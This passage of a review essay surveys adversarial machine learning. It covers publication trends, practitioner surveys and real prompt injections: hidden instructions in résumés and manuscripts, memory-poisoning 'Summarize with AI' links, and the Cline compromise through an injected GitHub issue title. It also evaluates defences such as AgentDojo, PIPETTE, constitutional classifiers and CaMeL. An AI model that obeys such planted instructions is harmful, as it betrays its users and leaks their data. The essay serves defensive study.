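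That share has probably grown since, given how fast the preprints multiplied. But more papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. Evertz and colleagues found at least one of nine methodological problems in each of the 72 papers, which discussed only 15.7% of the problems present. A common problem was failing to record exactly which version of a model was tested. In their own tests, resistance to jailbreaks varied between versions, so a reader who knows only the model's name may not be able to reproduce a result.

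### More attacks than defences

The 16 reviews in Zhang's sample cite 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers across all venues, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio is 2.10 at security venues (189 to 90) and 1.12 at AI venues (332 to 297). Defences slightly outnumber attacks among the remaining papers, which are preprints or come from other venues. Zhang could calculate a ratio for 15 of the 21 surveys in a second sample, and the average was 2.15.

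Zhang argues that researchers have better reasons to publish attacks than defences. An attack paper only has to show that one system fails under one set of conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slower or less accurate. Every new product also gives attackers a new target. A defence may weaken protection against another threat, and the next attack may make it obsolete.

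Attacks and defences also require different resources. In one of the reviews Zhang cites, researchers copied neural networks by taking physical measurements of the hardware in a laboratory, with fairly ordinary equipment. Preventing this may require redesigned chips, which a university group can't easily produce. Companies can build such protections but have little reason to publish them, so more defences are probably in use than have been published.

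Zhang considers two objections. The first is that a young field should study attacks before it builds defences, since a defence against a poorly understood threat may be useless. Zhang accepts this for some new areas but finds it unconvincing for adversarial examples or membership inference, which researchers have studied for years. The gap between attacks and defences opened around 2016 and widened until about 2022, when one might have expected it to close. (It appears to narrow afterwards, but the reviews had not yet had time to cite the newest papers.)

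The second objection is that enough defences already exist, and the real difficulty is getting them into products without unacceptable cost or delay. Zhang partly agrees and extends the proposal to engineering and maintenance, but still wants more public research on defences, because outsiders can't check or build on a protection that stays inside a company.

The numbers support this argument less strongly than the reasoning does. The overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews list 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. Removing the review of black-box attacks lowers the ratio to 1.10, while removing a review of certified defences, which cites 162 defence papers and 19 attack papers, raises it to 1.92. The ratio also varies among surveys of the same subject, ranging from 0.81 to 5.13 across four surveys of language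 models in the second sample.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Zhang classifies tools that stop cameras from recognising people's faces as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, although the people who use them would call them a defence. The paper acknowledges that its sample shows how reviewers represent the field and recommends a larger independent count.

Even a perfect count would not explain the ratio of attack papers to defence papers. In 2020 Carlini complained that each major conference was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, so researchers were probably not avoiding the subject. Defences that survived a competent attack were scarce. Zhang's method would count the 13 defences that Tramèr's group broke that year as 13 defence papers, and the paper that broke them all as one attack paper. More defence papers of the same quality would improve the ratio without making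 anyone safer. Incentives to test defences properly might help more, which is compatible with Zhang's proposal but doesn't follow from the ratio.

### Research groups and careers

Biggio and Roli's group at the University of Cagliari developed gradient attacks on PDF detectors before adversarial examples were widely known in the field. Barreno and Nelson studied attacks on learning systems at Berkeley in the same decade, and David Wagner later supervised Carlini's doctorate there. Szegedy, Goodfellow and Kurakin made Google the centre of early work on images. At MIT, Mądry's group studied adversarial training and, with Ilyas, the causes of adversarial examples.

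Several groups moved from classifiers to generative models with little change in method. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon made the patterned glasses of 2016 and led the work on jailbreak suffixes in 2023. Tramèr, who now leads a group at ETH Zurich, has attacked both image defences and language models. Nicolas Papernot, who proposed defensive distillation, runs a group at the University of Toronto that studies privacy as well as security. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, contributed to the first paper on indirect prompt injection, and several of its researchers worked with Evertz on the study of methodological problems.

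Articles from Tsinghua University, whose team won the 2017 image contest, average 57.2 citations in ETO's data, the second-highest figure among the ten most productive organisations. None of the Western groups named above is in that top ten, even when ETO counts only highly cited articles. Size is part of the reason, since the Chinese Academy of Sciences has many institutes and a university group may have a dozen members. Their absence also shows how narrow the usual history of the field is, since it covers only a few dozen famous papers out of tens of thousands.

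Many of the people behind those papers have since changed employers. In 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues tested the 13 defences, Tramèr was at Stanford, Carlini at Google, Wieland Brendel at the University of Tübingen and Mądry at MIT. Mądry later joined OpenAI, and Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Javier Rando, Carlini and others argue in one essay that the field's problems are getting harder. The 2025 version lists Rando and Carlini with academic or Google affiliations, and the 2026 version lists both at Anthropic.

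Other researchers started companies or went to work for governments. A group from Carnegie Mellon, including Andy Zou, who worked on the jailbreak suffixes, founded Gray Swan, which runs the agent contests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests commercial models and took part in the 2025 poisoning study.

These moves give researchers resources that universities can't offer, including unreleased models, internal logs and enough computing power to train an attacker such as GPT-Red. They also mean that more of the people best able to find faults in a commercial model work for the company that sells it or for a competitor. Such companies publish some damaging results, as the large repeat test of October 2025 shows, but outsiders can't know how many remain unpublished.

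Carlini's recent papers show that researchers can change employers or topics and keep their old methods. His 2025 publications on ML Anthology's *Carlini, Nicholas* page include the test of whether language-model agents can break image defences. Another paper examines the small perturbations that artists add to their pictures to stop image generators from imitating their style, and finds that this protection is unreliable. Researchers had used bounded perturbations as attacks for years, but here they served as a defence against generative models, which failed when someone tried to break it.

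### Dating the shift

The shift to generative models can arguably be dated to 2020, 2022 or 2024, depending on the kind of evidence. Wallace's group attacked GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2020 Carlini's group showed that the same model would reproduce its training data. Both results were important, but few people followed them up at first. Singh and Gupta's search found nothing eligible for 2021. The gap between attack and defence papers in Zhang's sample, most of which concerns older topics, was widest that year.

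The year 2022 fits the public record better, because users were posting prompt injections by September and ChatGPT jailbreaks by early December. Papers appeared later, and the Promptfoo collection contains only three from the first half of 2023.

The change was clear in the literature by 2024, when the count reached 194 papers, more than four times the 2023 total, and language models had appeared in the programmes of the main security conferences. But 2024 is slightly late as a starting date for research, because the sharpest proportional rise came in the second half of 2023. The count went from three papers to 42 in that period, soon after Zou's group released a method that anyone with an open model could run. Judged by paper counts, mid-2023 is a better starting date than any of the three dates.

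Work on agents is more recent still. Attacks that hijack a system's tools made up only 5% of distinct attacks at the end of 2023, and most of their growth has come since. None of the counts shows a corresponding fall in research on classifiers. The clearest declines are in the United States and Germany, but ETO's definition is so broad that it is unclear what kind of research declined there.

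## Surveys of practitioners and records of real attacks

Tens of thousands of papers show that researchers can attack machine learning systems, but not how often other people do. Evidence of how often this happens comes from surveys of the people who run these systems and from publicly reported attacks.

### What practitioners reported, 2020 to 2023

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Twenty-two of the organisations had good reason to worry about attacks because they worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, but only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their models. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was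 more concerned about targeted phishing emails and malware.

When the interviewers asked which attack would hurt most, poisoning got ten votes. Model stealing, in which an outsider copies a model by querying it, got six. Adversarial examples, the main subject of research at the time, got two, and nobody chose physical adversarial examples. Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning ranked so high because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post offensive remarks in 2016. The votes therefore reflect which attacks people feared, and may have little to do with which ones they had experienced.

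In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. Of those 24, nine gave no description or one too vague to interpret, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency. Only five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of those five had seen self-driving cars misread images and doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose, which leaves three practitioners, or about 2% of the sample.

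One of the three reported that job seekers spammed a system to work out the best strategy. Another wrote vaguely about systems retrained to give false outputs. The third described workers who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and stalled or sabotaged the work. In answer to a different question, a participant mentioned users who tested comments to learn what triggered a spam filter and then shared their findings. None of this required computing a gradient, except possibly the retraining.

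The survey could count only attacks that somebody had noticed. A successful evasion looks like any other item the system let through, so the true number may be higher.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% let outsiders both see the model and submit inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires, while 34.6% allowed the access needed for a black-box attack. These figures measure only access, and a model that outsiders can reach isn't necessarily easy to fool or worth attacking.

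The survey also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that published black-box attacks need.

| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners | Published evasion attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

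Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers had focused on a middle range that rarely occurs in practice. I think the table justifies less criticism of researchers than that.

 An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or absent, which covers about 24% of the sample.

The survey included a similar criticism of poisoning research. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few systems matched that assumption, because most practitioners took either none or a great deal of their data from public sources. The share of data altered matters less, at least for language models, given the later finding that about 250 documents can implant a backdoor. Almost half the practitioners (48.1%) also fine-tuned third-party models, which an attacker could have poisoned beforehand.

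The researchers collected these answers between April and July 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the percentages don't cover prompt injection. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) uses more recent interviews to examine awareness and attitudes, such as whether a security background makes people more concerned and whether time and money affect which protections they adopt. The interviews aren't designed to measure how often attacks happen.

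### What attackers of classifiers did instead

At a research seminar in July 2022, where Grosse presented survey results, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which human experts had to check. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades. Another collection of real phishing pages includes a fake Facebook login form with the logo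 in capitals and a different typeface.

This sample can't rule out gradient attacks. A phishing page pushed well past the classifier's boundary, as in the 2013 attack by Biggio's group, would not be among the pages the classifier was uncertain about. A finished page also doesn't show how its maker chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but write, "we cannot prove it (yet)".

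Facebook's spam detector suggests why attackers may not bother to target the machine learning model itself. The detector has four layers, which combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the system doesn't respond immediately, spammers may not know which message led to their detection or whether a model was involved. By contrast, black-box attacks in research papers usually assume that the attacker gets an answer to every query.

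Researchers also tend to measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal might well prefer the faster method. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none included human labour.

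Later work has not documented any criminal use of gradient attacks, though the first ones on PDF detectors are more than a decade old. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes researchers' gradient attack on a malware detector in commercial use, but suggests that a real attacker might make random changes and keep the best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding of Apruzzese's group that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. Intruders can't normally see such a detector's parameters or query it, and blind changes to their traffic are much easier to make.

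### How attacks enter the records

In 2020 Kumar and colleagues called for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on ATT&CK, a list of hacking techniques that security teams already used. MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that maintains ATT&CK, now runs such a catalogue, called ATLAS. It numbers and describes each technique, and links techniques to case studies, which outsiders can propose. The case studies include both real attacks and exercises by researchers.

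The AI Incident Database relies on published reports. Anyone can submit one, and editors decide whether it qualifies. An attack will be missing if the victim didn't notice it or kept it quiet, or if nobody thought it worth writing about, as is probably true of most spam that gets past a filter. The search by Apruzzese's group, which found nothing, is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Both collections are useful for learning how a particular attack worked. To estimate how common attacks are, researchers need to search a large set of documents whose size they know.

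### Hidden text in résumés and manuscripts

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector first looked for text people could not see, such as letters smaller than 4 points or almost the same colour as the background. A language model then classified the text as either a deliberate attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

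More than 90% of these contained only hidden keywords, such as skills or invented experience. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection, but it is closer to the old spammer's trick of adding "campus" to a message. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models became common. Only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained instructions to a model, going by the percentages for each part of the collection.

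In the part of the collection that goes back to 2019, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise. That is possible, although most of these applicants hid keywords, not instructions.

They also call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but their checks don't establish that. On a subset of the résumés, they ran a second detector and inspected samples by hand. The first detector had flagged 793 résumés, and they estimated that 683 of these were real cases. The second found 41 real cases that the first had missed, which brings the total to 724, still fewer than 793. They found no cases in a sample of 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but if 1% of such résumés were real cases, a sample of that size would contain none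 more than a third of the time. The true rate could be somewhat above or below their estimate.

The study counted attempts but did not measure whether they helped anyone get a job. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were similar and few of them cheated, but the advantage collapsed when many cheated.

Some scientists have hidden instructions in their manuscripts for language models that reviewers might use. *Publish to Perish* (2025) dates the discovery of this practice to June 2025. The following month, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 preprints containing such instructions. Ten told the model only to write a positive review, and three told it to recommend acceptance. At least one specified which strengths to praise.

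*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that in controlled studies, hidden instructions have raised AI reviewers' ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses they reported. It is unclear whether any of the 18 manuscripts benefited, since a reviewer would have had to use a model and accept its verdict. The 18 are a tiny fraction of the papers on arXiv, though authors who chose less obvious wording may have escaped notice.

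### Instructions on websites

Microsoft (2026) found businesses planting instructions in AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its long-term memory, it may favour the company in later conversations. Because the instruction arrives as if the user had typed it, even a model that could perfectly separate its user's words from a web page could still follow it.

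Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in links sent by email. All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free software for making the buttons was available. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, misreported the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies".

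Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time. It documents no actual loss and illustrates the danger with imaginary cases, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier. It also doesn't give the total number of links or clicks, so a rate can't be calculated from the 31 companies.

For web pages in general, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed about 15,300 injections among 1.2 billion web addresses, or one in 78,000. The paper calls the practice widespread, which seems too strong for such a low rate. Site owners who object to automated agents placed some of the injections as a defense.

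Google searched Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found that most apparent prompt injections were examples in articles about the subject. SecurityWeek reports that the rest included pranks, attempts to deter AI agents or influence search results, and some malicious attacks. One malicious instruction was to delete all the user's files, but Google considered it unlikely to work, according to the post quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though this is hard to interpret without the starting number. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025. The search did not cover social media, where people have also seen injections.

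### A confirmed compromise

On 17 February 2026, someone published an altered version of Cline, an AI programming assistant. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, confirms that the intruder used a stolen credential for npm, a public registry from which programmers install software. The altered version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking. Programmers downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

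The credential was probably stolen through another AI agent, which Cline used to sort bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with an account could file a report, and the agent might obey an instruction in the report's title. On 9 February, Khan (2026) disclosed in *Clinejection* that an attacker could use this weakness to steal the credentials for publishing new versions. He had tested the attack only on a copy of the project, according to his update quoted by the AI Incident Database.

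Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an unknown actor exploiting the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The credential used in the attack was probably stolen earlier, because Cline's maintainers removed the agent about half an hour after Khan published. Removing the agent would not have cancelled a credential that someone had already copied. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists test reports from 31 January by an account it identifies as the attacker's.

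The attack caused clear harm, because thousands of downloads installed software that nobody had requested. Some of those downloads may have been automatic, and there is no confirmed figure for money or data lost. One case can't show how common such compromises are, but gradient attacks on classifiers have no documented equivalent. The first step needed only an account and a sentence in English, and the later steps relied on ordinary security weaknesses. The agent had broad privileges, and the credentials for Cline's nightly test versions could also publish the version that everyone used.

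## Tests of defences for generative systems

Developers can defend a generative system by training the model to resist attacks, using classifiers to check its inputs and outputs, and restricting what the surrounding software allows the model to do if an attack succeeds. Any of these defences can make the system less useful. For example, an agent that never opens email is immune to prompt injections in email but cannot handle a user's messages. Tests therefore have to measure usefulness as well as security.

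### AgentDojo

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, a widely used test of both, in 2024. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank, and gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks. Each attack test pairs one of these tasks with a goal for the attacker, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The software plants an injection in material the agent has to read, then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

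Researchers usually report three figures. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, and utility under attack is the share it completes with an injection present. The attack success rate is the share of task-injection pairs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in one run, so high utility under attack doesn't mean the agent was safe.

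AgentDojo's built-in attacks are fixed texts, and a defence that stops them may fail against new ones. Paying people to write new ones is expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests the idea of showing untrusted text to the model as an image, seven specialists spent 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 injection strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model. (That 13% pools attacks delivered as text with attacks delivered as images, so it isn't the failure rate of the defence.)

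### Refusals and ranked instructions

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. The main drawback is that the model may also refuse legitimate requests, and reducing either wrongful refusals or harmful compliance can increase the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives an example from tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in production. The model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, and it refused malicious requests least often.

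When a user asks a model to summarise an email that contains a prompt injection, the model has to use the email's contents and ignore any instructions in it. Refusing would fail the user, who has done nothing wrong and still wants the summary. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, then the user's, then any in a web page or a tool's output. The training examples include conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher one.

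OpenAI built this training into GPT-OSS-20B, an open model released in 2025. When He and colleagues ran five kinds of fixed attack on it in AgentDojo, the attacks succeeded on 47% of pairs on average. An automated attacker that kept rewriting its injections succeeded on 37 of 40. The training was therefore far from enough, but how much it helped is unknown because there was no version of the model without the ranking for comparison.

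Meta-SecAlign, another training method, teaches a model to prefer the reply that serves the user over the one the attacker wants. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 13.5% to 0.8%. Benign utility, which measures how well the agent performs when it isn't under attack, fell by about a quarter, from 40.2% to 29.9%.

### Adversarial training on collected attacks

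A developer who wants to train an agent on attacks usually runs an automated attacker, collects every injection that works, and trains the agent on the collection. He et al. tested whether a larger collection produces a safer agent, as one would expect, using two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, with a reward whenever the target agent obeys.

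The first target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice pairs from a different benchmark. PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs and RL-Hammer 33.39%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it when it finished the user's task without doing the attacker's. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo pairs with three new attacks. One used fixed texts, and in the other two a language model revised the injection after each failure, up to about 250 times per pair.

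They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, and with simpler training in which the agent copies recordings of correct behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 pairs were hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks. The last column is for an attacker that He and colleagues designed.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on the new attacker's attacks |
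|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (4,282 attacks) | 19 (7,132 attacks) | 8 (8,299 attacks) |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (1,671 attacks) | 11 (1,783 attacks) | 4 (2,112 attacks) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith found more attacks on both models, yet its collection gave the worse defence in three of the four set-ups. Only the first row shows a big gap, and the others differ by one or two cases, which could easily be chance. The results support the claim that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but they are weak evidence that it makes one less safe. He and colleagues also chose the 40 pairs because fixed attacks had already worked on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so 19 out of 40 comes from a stress test and is a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary tasks.

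Their explanation is that the attackers repeat themselves. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can collect reward by using the trick everywhere. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper had reported that the tool satisfied this mechanism by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of these reworded attacks may therefore learn to resist only a few tricks.

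To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, leaving out the details of the task. They turned each description into a list of numbers, made these lists the columns of a table X, and solved

minimise over D and Γ: ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α·Σ|Γᵢⱼ|.

D contains 32 basic strategies, and Γ records how much of each strategy a description uses. The second term pushes most entries of Γ to zero, so a few strategies must account for each attack. Another language model then scored from 0 to 1 how well the strategies explained attacks outside the collection. As RL-Hammer's collection of attacks on Qwen3-4B grew, its score levelled off at about 0.2, while PISmith's score stagnated or fell.

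The new attacker gets an additional reward of

s·(1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and E is the score of that attack against the strategies found so far. A successful attack of a familiar kind therefore earns almost nothing extra. Its collection reached a score of about 0.6 on Qwen3-4B and produced the safest agent in every row of the table. It was also the largest collection in each case, which makes it hard to separate variety from quantity. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and they haven't checked the scores against human judgement or claimed that narrow coverage is the only cause.

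The second half of PIPETTE deals with usefulness. A single reward at the end of a task treats an agent that gives up the same as one that obeys the attacker. He and colleagues therefore also rewarded individual tokens by

log [ p(token | told to ignore the injection) / p(token | told to obey it) ],

which is positive for tokens that belong to the safe course of action. They trained the agent to check before each action whether it served the user's request. Qwen3-4B's benign utility rose from 61.9% to 65.0%, while plain reinforcement learning on the same attacks had lowered it to 59.8%.

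Attackers that revise their injections succeeded against the full method in between zero and four of the 40 cases on the three models tested. But those attackers used a model with only 4 billion parameters and their standard prompts, which contained no instructions about PIPETTE. Tramèr's group had repeatedly found the same omission in papers on image defences. Nobody has yet reported an attack designed against PIPETTE, so these low success rates are provisional.

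### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented filters for jailbreaks. The "constitution" is a written description of what content to block and allow. A language model uses it to generate many examples of both, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier reads the user's message and another reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

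That version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, set out to lower both figures and fix a weakness in the output classifier, which had judged replies without seeing the questions. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one "exchange" classifier that reads the reply together with the conversation. It worked better but used 50% more computation.

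The final system reduced computation by checking most conversations with only a linear probe. The probe uses internal values that the model already computes for each token as it writes. It turns a weighted sum of them into a probability of harm, with the same formula that the Waseda program uses to select papers. This takes thousands of times less computation than running even a small separate classifier. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full classifier, whose score the system then averages with the probe's.

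Testers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that would work on most questions in a field. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the earlier design | Real requests refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
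| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The refusal rate clearly fell. At 0.05%, it is one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. The gain in security is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the third system's rate that chance is 48%, so the results don't show whether the last two systems differ in security.

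Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme used considerable effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the third system. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but don't list each group's results.

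A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may also make the model less capable. Two techniques that had evaded the earlier classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% and 32%. Because the drops differed so much, an attacker might find a technique that reduces capability less.

Wrongful blocking remains a problem in current products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that Fable's classifiers will still block some benign requests, because the company chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills. Anthropic also has Claude assess conversations after it replies. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, this catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with 1% false positives.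 If 100 of 100,000 conversations were harmful, the system would flag about 78 of them and roughly 1,000 innocent ones. That is tolerable for later review, which is all Anthropic uses the system for, but it would be a poor basis for blocking.

### CaMeL on one email task

Filters and training a model to resist attacks make an attack less likely to work. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, is meant to make some attacks impossible even if the model is vulnerable to them. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed using two models, one that can act but never sees untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but can't act.

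*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) works through an example request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model reads the request, and nothing else, and writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, asks for Bob's address in it, and sends a reminder to that address.
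2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the email with a tag marking it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address. The result inherits the untrusted tag.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

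Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The privileged model never receives this instruction, and the program it has already written contains no forwarding step. A subtler injection might cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address as Bob's. Willison's original design would then have sent the reminder to the stranger, a flaw that CaMeL's inventors pointed out. The tags and the policy in step 4 are meant to catch this substitution.

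*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can take only the actions in a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches the agent follows, but can't add a new one. The policies restrict which data may go into each action, and how well they protect depends on how well they are written.

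Some tasks don't fit this design. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from a colleague says, the email has to determine the actions, but the privileged model can't read it. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* describes this failure and adds that the quarantined model may not know enough about the task to extract the right information.

The guarantee also doesn't cover false information in the data. An assistant protected by CaMeL could still tell its user that the café with the hidden line on its web page has the best carrot cake in town, because a misleading summary requires no forbidden action. The user may also believe a phishing email that the agent has accurately passed on. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies and answer requests for approval, which Willison expects people to start accepting without reading.

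He and colleagues ran CaMeL and several other defences on AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B and averaged the results over five kinds of fixed attack. The other defences included Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and PromptGuard and PIGuard, which are classifiers for detecting injections.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
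| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

The classifiers barely reduce usefulness when there is no attack. During an attack, they discard the whole email or document, including the part the user needed. CaMeL's 1.7% doesn't necessarily break its guarantee, since an injection can still corrupt data within a permitted step. PIPETTE does best on every measure, but its inventors ran these tests. A model of this size also probably puts CaMeL at a disadvantage, because the privileged model has to write a correct program without seeing the data.

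CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's inventors, connected three agents that each ran CaMeL without extra policies, and planted an instruction in a database. A coordinator got information on job applicants from the database agent and told a third agent to send a summary to a colleague, Julie. The coordinator treated the summary as untrusted data but pasted it into its request to the third agent, whose privileged model read the request as coming from its user. The third agent sent the data to both Julie and an outside address.

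The repair passes untrusted data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repair. Someone looking for the hole can exploit it despite the 0.2% rate, so a low rate on a benchmark may be little evidence that a system is secure. The repair made the agents less useful, but only modestly with the strongest models.

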